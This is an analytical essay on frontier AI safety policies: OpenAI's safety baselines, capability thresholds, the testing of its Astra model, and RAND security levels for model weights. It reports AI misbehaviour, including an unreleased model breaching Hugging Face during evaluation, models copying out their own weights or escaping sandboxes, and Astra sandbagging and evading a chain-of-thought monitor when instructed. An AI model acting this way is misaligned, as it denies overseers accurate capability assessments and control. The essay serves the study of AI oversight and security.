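# Safety baselines for frontier AI models: protecting the weights, restricting deployment and restricting development

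## The three baselines and what they protect against

A safety baseline is a minimum condition that an AI developer sets for itself in advance. Once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, the developer must meet the condition before keeping the model, releasing it or developing it further. OpenAI published three such baselines in December 2023. Asset protection requires the developer to guard the model against theft, a deployment restriction limits its release, and a development restriction limits further work on it. Several other AI companies have the same kinds of rules, mostly under different names.

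The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. At the end of training, a company has a set of files containing the model's weights, the learned numbers (usually many billions) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Producing the weights takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, but copying them takes neither. Anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further, without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, lists model weights among the company's "critical assets", along with training data and customer data.

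A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, for example by training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. They add others to the systems on which they run the model, such as filters that block requests, account monitoring, identity checks, or an isolated computing environment (a "sandbox") that limits what the model can reach. Someone else who has a copy of the weights can run the model without this second group of safeguards.

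It also matters who uses the model. External deployment makes a model available to people outside the developer, through a chat service, a programming interface or a download. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often well before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) puts a research stage before both, in which the developer trains and tests the model in sandboxes, and a safety review between each stage and the next.

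### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route is theft, in which a foreign government, a criminal group or an employee with the right access copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The thief's aim depends on what the model can do. In a 2023 hypothetical about a dangerously persuasive model, OpenAI named foreign disinformation groups as likely thieves.

Someone can misuse a released model without breaking in, by signing up as a customer and asking it for help with something terrible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the document that contained the 2023 baselines, gives as examples professional hackers who use a model to automate their attacks and terrorists who consult one to fix problems in making a biological weapon.

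The remaining route is for the model itself to take a harmful action that nobody authorized. It may do so because training gave it aims or habits its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, or because an adversary has subverted it. OpenAI's legal framework has a broader category, "loss of control", for cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. All of this can happen during training or testing, before the model has any customers.

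That last point was fairly abstract until July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed a "security incident during model evaluation" that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) drew the general lesson that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable.

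Each baseline mainly protects against one of these routes. Asset protection guards against theft. Deployment restrictions guard against misuse of the released model, either by withholding the model or by limiting who may use it and what it will do for them. Development restrictions guard against a model that acts on its own, because they apply while the company is training the model or using it in-house, whether or not it plans a release.

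### Why no baseline can stand in for another

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists three claims that the company could use to argue that malicious users will not cause severe harm: the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to trick it, monitoring catches the people who get past the refusals, or only people the company has reason to trust have access. None of these claims would hold if someone stole the weights. The thief could train the refusals away, run the model on servers that the developer does not monitor, and use it without the company's approval. A company that relied only on safeguards against misuse would therefore also be relying, implicitly, on its security against theft.

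Protecting the weights does not stop customers from misusing the model, though. A customer can request help with a cyberattack through the ordinary interface while the weights stay encrypted in a guarded data centre.

Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it. However, the weights remain on the developer's disks, where they may be just as attractive to a thief, and the model still runs in training clusters and on employees' computers. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example, because the model involved was unreleased and a rule about release could not have prevented the breach.

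The development restriction can prevent a more dangerous model from being built, but a company still needs the other two baselines to prevent theft and misuse of the models it already has. The 2023 rule allows development to continue well past the point at which a model becomes worth stealing. Even when a company stops a training run, the version it has saved so far remains on disk, and customers still have access to the models it has already released.

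The three routes can overlap, so they don't pair quite so neatly with the three baselines. In 2023, one of the abilities that put a model at the top risk level was copying itself out of the company despite the security in place at the time, in which case the model would be stealing its own weights. The 2025 framework contains a related worry. If a model with strong hacking skills could also carry out long tasks without direction, and got around the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it, OpenAI could lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. Security controls therefore have to hold against the model itself as well as against people outside. According to OpenAI's post of November 2026, the company concluded after the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it extended monitoring to every internal deployment in which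 a model can use tools.

### The text of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, sets out the three baselines in about a page under the heading "Safety baselines". OpenAI presented them as additions to the measures it already took before and after a release, such as training models to refuse and hiring people to attack them in tests.

The document covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people, including by human extinction. In 2025 OpenAI changed "many" to a more specific threshold, the death or grave injury of thousands. OpenAI's legal framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model might therefore pose a risk covered by the legal framework that is still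 below the level of harm for which OpenAI designed the baselines.

A footnote also defines deployment as the range of ways of "releasing a technology for external impact" and development as the range of "activities to enhance the technology". Read literally, these definitions leave a gap, because an employee who uses a finished but unreleased model for everyday programming is not releasing anything and is not necessarily enhancing the model. This gap is harder to overlook with models that work for hours on the company's own systems than it was in 2023, when models could do little without step-by-step instructions.

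OpenAI graded a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation").

Under asset protection, OpenAI committed to hardening its security by the time any model reached high risk, as assessed before safeguards, so that nobody could bypass the safeguards by exfiltrating the model (moving it out of the company's systems without permission). This might include protecting know-how, such as secret training methods, and limiting access to a short list of named people.

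Under the deployment rule, OpenAI could release only models whose risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. The company noted that limiting a release to trusted parties might itself be a safeguard that lowers the risk enough to meet this threshold.

Under the development rule, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk with safeguards was high or lower. Work to make a model safer could continue at any risk level. For a model at the critical level before safeguards, the company also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company first placed a model at that level in September 2026.

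Beyond that demand for evidence, the 2023 baselines contain almost nothing about a model that acts on its own. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI divided its safeguards into containment measures, which address the risks of possessing a frontier model, and deployment measures, which address the risks of using one. This division fits theft and misuse well but fits a model that breaks out of a test much less well, although autonomy was one of the capabilities OpenAI tracked.

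The 2025 version is much more explicit. It treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems with separate safeguards, and it requires safeguards against misalignment before a model with high hacking ability is used at large scale inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, calls this "much better" than the old text's single sentence on alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objects that OpenAI has not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection has force because a company can easily satisfy a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards if it alone decides what is sufficient. The 2023 text has the same weakness, because OpenAI's security team was to assess the security measures it had put in place itself.

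### The same rules under other names

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the general idea behind this kind of rule earlier in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. OpenAI acknowledged the earlier work in its own document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had published by December 2025.

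All twelve policies in METR's comparison contain safeguards for deployed models, and eleven contain security measures for the weights. Nine include conditions for halting a deployment. Eight include conditions for halting development; the exceptions are those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Companies seem to find it easier to promise safeguards and security than to promise to halt deployment or development. However, METR counted only whether each element is present, so a vague commitment counts the same as a firm one.

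The table below matches the 2023 baselines to parts of three policies. Some entries are descriptions because not every company gives its rule a title. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind columns use the versions in METR's December 2025 comparison, and companies revise these policies often.

| Baseline of 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 |
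|---|---|---|---|
| Asset protection | Security controls | Security safeguards | Security mitigations |
| Restricting deployment | Safeguards against malicious users | Deployment safeguards | Deployment mitigations |
| Restricting development | Safeguards during development; halt to further development | Limits on further training | Conditions for halting development |

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the column is no longer headed "Safety baselines". The company had by then dropped the labels "low" and "medium" and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment, while one with Critical capability could open new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. The 2023 rules are still recognizable in these thresholds, but their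 text has been superseded.

The 2025 version is also due to change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together, which Axios reported as a rewrite. The thresholds were still in use that autumn. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released a model built to find and exploit security flaws, rated it Critical under the framework, and gave access to a small group of vetted customers.

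## How measured risk sets each baseline in motion

Before OpenAI gives a model a rating such as Critical, it works out how the model could contribute to a disaster, decides what the model would have to be able to do, and tests whether it can. The result determines which safeguards the company must have in place.

### From threat model to safeguards

A threat model describes who could cause a particular harm, what stops them now, and how an AI model might remove that obstacle. In biology, one of the main obstacles is probably laboratory skill, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the first model the company rated Critical. Someone can read about a procedure and still fail to make it work, because much of the knowledge comes from practice and isn't in textbooks.

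Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and the company must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, new (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met all five criteria in April 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

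Each area has a High and a Critical threshold, paraphrased in the table below. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw in software, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A hardened target is one with strong defences.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
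| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the speed of 2024 |

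OpenAI tests its models for the skills a novice would need to make a weapon, because it can't give a model to several hundred novices and wait to see whether one of them makes one. Most of these tests are automated ("scalable evaluations"), because the company now releases models too often to run a long study each time. Each one has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the real threshold. For example, one biology test contains 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts, and Astra scored 55.78%.

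A "deep dive" is a slower and more expensive check on the automated results. It might involve experts probing the model by hand, a laboratory study, or tests by an outside organization.

In both kinds of test, OpenAI tries to find out how much a determined adversary could get from the model, which is called elicitation. The testers use the most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company planned to publish the weights, the testers would also train the model further for the dangerous task, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same.

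Refusals can greatly lower a score. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had declined to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%. Without this adjustment, training the model to refuse would have made it look less capable, and a thief who trained the refusals away would have had a more dangerous model than OpenAI's rating indicated.

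The testers put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. It doesn't have to follow the scores mechanically. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High capability in biology and fell short on the fourth, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High.

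If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could still happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI has also committed to start work on safeguards before any formal finding.

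OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The 2025 version ties testing mainly to deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any internal agent that substantially advances what AI can do. OpenAI tests a model partway through training if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. That is a sensible use of effort if the forecasts are good, but it makes testing during training depend more on the company's judgement.

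### Why a test result is a lower bound

A high score shows that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. The model can do more, without any change to its weights, if someone later writes a better prompt, connects it to better tools or lets it work for longer. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in the real world.

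In a hypothetical example OpenAI gave in 2023, its staff discover a much more effective way of prompting and now forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity when its training finishes within six months. Under the 2023 rules, that forecast alone is enough to trigger the baselines, even though neither the model nor the training plan has changed.

The tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. Answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than rescuing the experiment, so a model could pass the test and still be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI accordingly notes in its legal framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't prove that it has. A model that can't do the easy version of a task presumably can't do the hard one. But this inference depends on good elicitation, since a model that failed the easy version because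 of a poor prompt might manage the hard one with a better prompt.

Results often neither show that a model has reached a threshold nor rule it out. OpenAI says that in such cases it has treated models as over the threshold, even without direct evidence. This mattered a great deal for Astra.

### The 2023 rule as an algorithm

The original baselines are simple enough to write as an algorithm. Code the four risk levels as numbers: Low is 0, Medium is 1, High is 2 and Critical is 3. Let *p* be the model's highest level in any category before safeguards, and let *q* be its highest level in any category after safeguards. The rules are then:

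- If *p* ≥ 2, or OpenAI forecasts that it will be, harden security by the time the model reaches that level.
- Release the model only if *q* ≤ 1.
- Develop the model further only if *q* ≤ 2, except for work that makes it safer.
- If *p* = 3, also obtain dependable evidence that the model will not start Critical-level tasks on its own initiative.

Security depends on *p* because a thief can remove the safeguards. The limits on deployment and development depend on *q* because OpenAI still controls the model and its safeguards still work.

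OpenAI planned to find *p* by testing versions of the model without safeguards, including some it had trained specifically for the misuse being tested, and to find *q* by repeating the tests with the safeguards in place. Each number is the maximum across the four categories, so a model that was harmless in three and Critical in the fourth counted as Critical.

Most models of the period triggered none of this. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating that small reasoning model Medium overall before safeguards. The model was rated Medium for persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity. So *p* was 1, below the level at which OpenAI had to harden its security.

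Now take a more dangerous, imaginary model:

| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical (3) | High (2) |
| Biology | High (2) | Medium (1) |
| Highest level | *p* = 3 | *q* = 2 |

Since *p* is at least 2, OpenAI must harden its security. Since *q* is greater than 1, it may not release the model. It may continue to develop the model because *q* is no greater than 2, but it also needs the evidence of alignment because *p* is 3.

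The biological safeguards are good enough for a release, but the cyber safeguards are not. OpenAI would have to lower the cyber risk by one more level before it could release the model. If the cyber safeguards failed completely, *q* would rise to 3 and all development except safety work would have to stop.

The example also shows that using the same *q* for release and development is a weakness in the rule. A filter on customers' requests makes a release safer but doesn't stop a model from misbehaving during a training run. A company could therefore use such safeguards to lower *q* and satisfy the development rule without making development any safer.

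### What changed in April 2025

The 2025 version changed both the categories and the scoring. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category because it decided that the harms did not fit the five criteria, and it now handles persuasion through usage policies and misuse investigations. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "Research Categories", partly because studying nuclear weapons properly requires classified information. OpenAI also split up the old autonomy category. It still tracks self-improvement, but it moved a model's ability to carry out long tasks without direction, and its ability to survive and copy itself without human help, to the research list.

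OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels on the grounds that they had played no practical part in its work. That is a little surprising, given that Medium was the limit for release in 2023. The bigger change is that OpenAI also dropped the score after safeguards. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The imaginary model is High in biology, so under the new rules OpenAI needs security controls that meet its High standard. Before a release, it also needs safeguards against misuse that meet that standard. The model is Critical in cybersecurity, so development has to halt until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard would involve. The model then needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release. The rules no longer use the second column of the table, which gives the levels after safeguards.

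In 2023, OpenAI would have had to secure the model and could have continued developing it, but could not have released it. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI must halt development until a Critical standard exists. It may then develop and release the model if the advisory group is confident in the safeguards and the leadership agrees.

Most safeguards, such as filters, don't change what a model can do. The 2023 scheme used the same four words for capability and for the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model rated "High" could be fairly capable with no safeguards or more capable with some. The 2025 version makes this clearer by separating the two. Under it, OpenAI is also meant to match each safeguard to a specific route to harm, and to decide how to measure whether the safeguard works and how well it has to work.

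The release decision became harder to check, however, because OpenAI alone decides whether safeguards are sufficient and publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later, after deciding that its safeguards were sufficient. To release it under the 2023 rule, the company would have had to claim that safeguards had reduced the cyber risk by two levels, from Critical to Medium. The 2023 framework defined a Medium model as one that makes a hacker considerably more productive at certain key tasks, for instance by halving the time they take. Outside testers could have tried to refute that claim by showing that the released model did more than this, but a claim that safeguards are "sufficient" is much harder to refute.

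OpenAI assigned the old scores itself too, but the 2023 rule at least had fixed limits against which anyone could compare a published score.

### How OpenAI found Astra to be Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI immediately tightened security around the model and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

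On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. Its evidence came from automated tests and longer exercises supervised by experts.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working exploit, with partial credit for intermediate steps.

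The flaws are old and public, so Astra's training data could have included descriptions of them, a problem researchers call contamination. In one clear case, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw from its training data. The company accepts that contamination may have inflated the score.

It therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra gained full control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. This makes it unlikely that memory alone explains Astra's performance. It doesn't show whether Astra is Critical, because the Critical definition concerns unknown flaws in many systems, and the 20 flaws were already known and all in one piece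 of software.

The expert-led exercises came closer to that definition. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of both products and has not named the products.

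Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings are less contradictory than they look because the test conditions differed. Irregular worked in sandboxes without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access and a large team of assistants. The targets also differed. If a test result is a lower bound on capability, one genuine success is stronger evidence than several failures elsewhere. The browser and operating-system results are therefore good evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems without human guidance.

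There is less evidence that it can do so across "many" such systems. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results suggest real limits. Based on the public evidence, the Critical rating looks like a reasonable precaution, and the August wording ("cannot rule out") perhaps better described what the tests had established.

Astra did not reach Critical in biology or High in self-improvement. Those findings depend on low scores, so they are more vulnerable to the testing problems described below.

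### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2025 policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared a basic design in which named capability levels trigger safeguards. OpenAI notes that its pair of reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, parallels Anthropic's practice. The levels differed enough that one company's rating doesn't translate directly into another's.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tied each capability threshold to a package of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. Its first weapons threshold, much like OpenAI's High, concerned help for people with a basic technical education. For AI research, the company asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It listed cyber operations as something to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. The hacking ability of a model like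 Astra would therefore have triggered OpenAI's strictest rules but no formal requirement under that version of Anthropic's policy.

In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Despite the similar name, these levels were closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical threshold. The company also set lower "alert thresholds" in its tests so that it would have some warning before a model reached one of these levels.

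### The objection that the thresholds are too high

Critics questioned OpenAI's thresholds as soon as it published them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the document but thought that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, as did the High threshold for autonomy. He worried that with Critical, "if you get this wrong all could be lost". If a model can already cause a catastrophe by the time it reaches a threshold, the developer may discover this too late to do much about it.

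OpenAI's framework contains a partial answer, because protection is supposed to start well before a model reaches Critical. Security and misuse safeguards apply from High, and the framework calls for extra safeguards during development if a model is forecast to reach Critical. The company also acts when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which in effect lowers the threshold. In August it tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it was ready to say that the model was Critical.

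It also admitted in 2023 that its thresholds were speculative, and has since moved some of them. The original Critical definition for cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 definition requires it to do so only in many hardened critical systems. Astra might well not have met the original definition, unless it qualified by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack.

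In biology the change went the other way. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could help anyone create a known threat. The 2025 table omits that criterion, and helping novices create known threats now counts as High. Self-improvement is harder to compare across the two versions, but the current threshold for High is demanding. Astra solved about 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and this was still below the indicative threshold. The objection therefore seems somewhat weaker than before for cybersecurity, but almost as strong elsewhere.

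### Models that recognize tests or underperform on purpose

All of this assumes that a model performs as well as it can in a test. A model that detects that it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would. It might also deliberately perform badly to appear less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging.

Astra often recognized tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies AI deception, examined Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. At a high setting, 41.1% of the samples showed that Astra was aware of being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo was testing honesty, not dangerous skills. It concluded that, partly because of this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.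 This is a problem for any rule like the one from 2023, which required "dependable evidence" of alignment for the most capable models.

To study sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to do it on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the chain of thought noticed the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, whereas it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model did try to sandbag covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for general readers, includes this among the most important facts about the release.

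OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. Astra's ability to hide poor performance is not evidence that it has done so of its own accord, and in other tests it kept to safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. Under the 2025 framework, if a model sandbags, testers should either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. This advice is reasonable, but testers can follow it only if they notice the sandbagging.

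Sandbagging can only make a model look weaker, so it casts no doubt on Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. But it could mean that Astra's ratings of below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement are too low. For biology, OpenAI also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse, which scored about the same as the ordinary version. Refusals therefore probably don't explain the low scores, but the test can't rule out that both versions deliberately underperformed.

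### Tests that wear out

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers call it saturated. OpenAI retired both automated tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because they were saturated, and it is considering retiring two of its four tests for High capability in biology for the same reason.

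A saturated test can still help a developer apply a threshold. A model with full marks has shown that it has the skill the test measures, so the developer can no longer use that test to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer then has to treat the model as over the threshold or look for better evidence. OpenAI did both with Astra. It acted in August on the suspicion that the model was over the threshold, and spent the following weeks on newer tests and expert exercises.

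Newer tests can also have faults. In one biology test that OpenAI has retired, a model had to pick the proteins that would bind to a target from a group of five, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of a model worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test's software included the words "single_true". Staff found the leak by reading through what the models had done, and could not have found it from the scores alone.

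Every new test also needs a new indicative threshold. For the virology questions, OpenAI could use the scores of human experts. In its three newest tests for Critical capability in biology, a model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments. This reduces the risk of contamination, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to say what score should cause alarm. It set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored well below all three. Astra came closer on an older test about whether altered viral shells would package properly. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI also describes as preliminary.

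## Asset protection: which attackers and which security level

The asset protection baseline requires a developer to secure a dangerous model against theft, but no security stops every attacker. Measures that stop an amateur may barely delay a foreign intelligence service. A promise to keep a model secure therefore means little unless the developer says which attackers it expects to stop.

### What a thief could take

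The finished weights are the most obvious target. Developers also save copies of the weights at intervals during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. A checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model, but it may predate the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, in which case a thief would not need to remove the refusals.

Training code is the software a developer uses to turn data and computing power into a model. Algorithmic secrets are the techniques and design know-how that make a model better or cheaper to train. According to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance. At that rate, a company with this year's methods needs roughly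 a third as much computing power as one with last year's for the same performance. A rival with plenty of chips could use stolen methods to build its own model without stealing any weights.

A developer can't undo any of these thefts. It can close the account of a customer who misuses a model, and it can patch a faulty filter, but it has no such control over a stolen copy on someone else's server. The thief can duplicate the copy, sell it or publish it, and the developer may never find out how many copies exist. A stolen model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in ten years, even after newer models have surpassed it. The developer also can't recover stolen secrets, such as a training method, once a rival's engineers have learned them.

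### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The usual way to describe security for weights comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time, money and existing access they can devote to one operation. They paired each class with a security level (SL) that should probably stop attackers in that class.

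| Class | Attackers | Rough size of one operation | Level that should stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
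| OC5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The top two attacker classes, OC4 and OC5, differ in the priority a state gives the operation as well as in skill. A powerful state can run many operations at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. A model that needed SL4 last year might therefore need SL5 this year just because a government has decided that the model matters more.

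The RAND team also listed 38 ways to get at the weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists them in nine categories, including running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials. An attacker might also walk into a data centre, tamper with a supplier's hardware, or bribe or blackmail an employee. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the team estimated how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, and the company later tested Astra.

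Attackers choose their route, so a company with excellent encryption can still be at SL2 if a modest bribe to an administrator would get them the weights. This makes the levels hard to achieve and hard to check. RAND wanted the scale to give developers and policymakers a shared language, and it does this well, but it doesn't provide a quick way for outsiders to tell what level a company has reached.

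In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scale to algorithmic secrets. They defined five more levels against the same five classes of attacker and found 44 attack routes, compared with 38 for weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and what its researchers know. A thief may also be able to learn a good idea in one conversation, without moving a very large file as they would to steal weights.

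Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated attacks through people, such as cultivating an employee as a source, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also reveal secrets by accident, at a conference or over dinner. The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it.

A company can set different security targets for weights and secrets, for instance SL4 for weights and SL2 for secrets. But the weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, so protecting secrets well also requires appropriate security for the weights.

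### The attackers each company plans to stop

The companies express their targets so differently that comparing them requires some interpretation. In the table, "novel weapons" means chemical or biological weapons that go beyond known ones.

| Document | Capability that triggers the security | Attackers or level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | "External and internal adversaries"; no class or RAND level |
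| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026): the company's own plan | Help with known or novel weapons | At least its ASL-3 standard, which covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies |
| The same policy: recommendations to the industry | Novel weapons; automated research | About SL4 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Weapons and cyber capabilities; faster AI research; automated AI research | Recommends about SL2, SL3 and SL4 respectively |

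OpenAI aligns its High standard with established frameworks such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, under which auditors examine a company's controls. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews access and keeps logs without assessing whether an intelligence service could break in. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI added that it screens and trains its staff and monitors for unusual activity, but it still did not name a class of attacker.

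In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic objects that nobody can judge a company's security level from principles like these. That seems right, because companies at SL2 and SL4 could both truthfully claim to limit access, encrypt their data and test their defences. The critic wants OpenAI to state which attackers it plans to withstand and which it doesn't, as Anthropic does.

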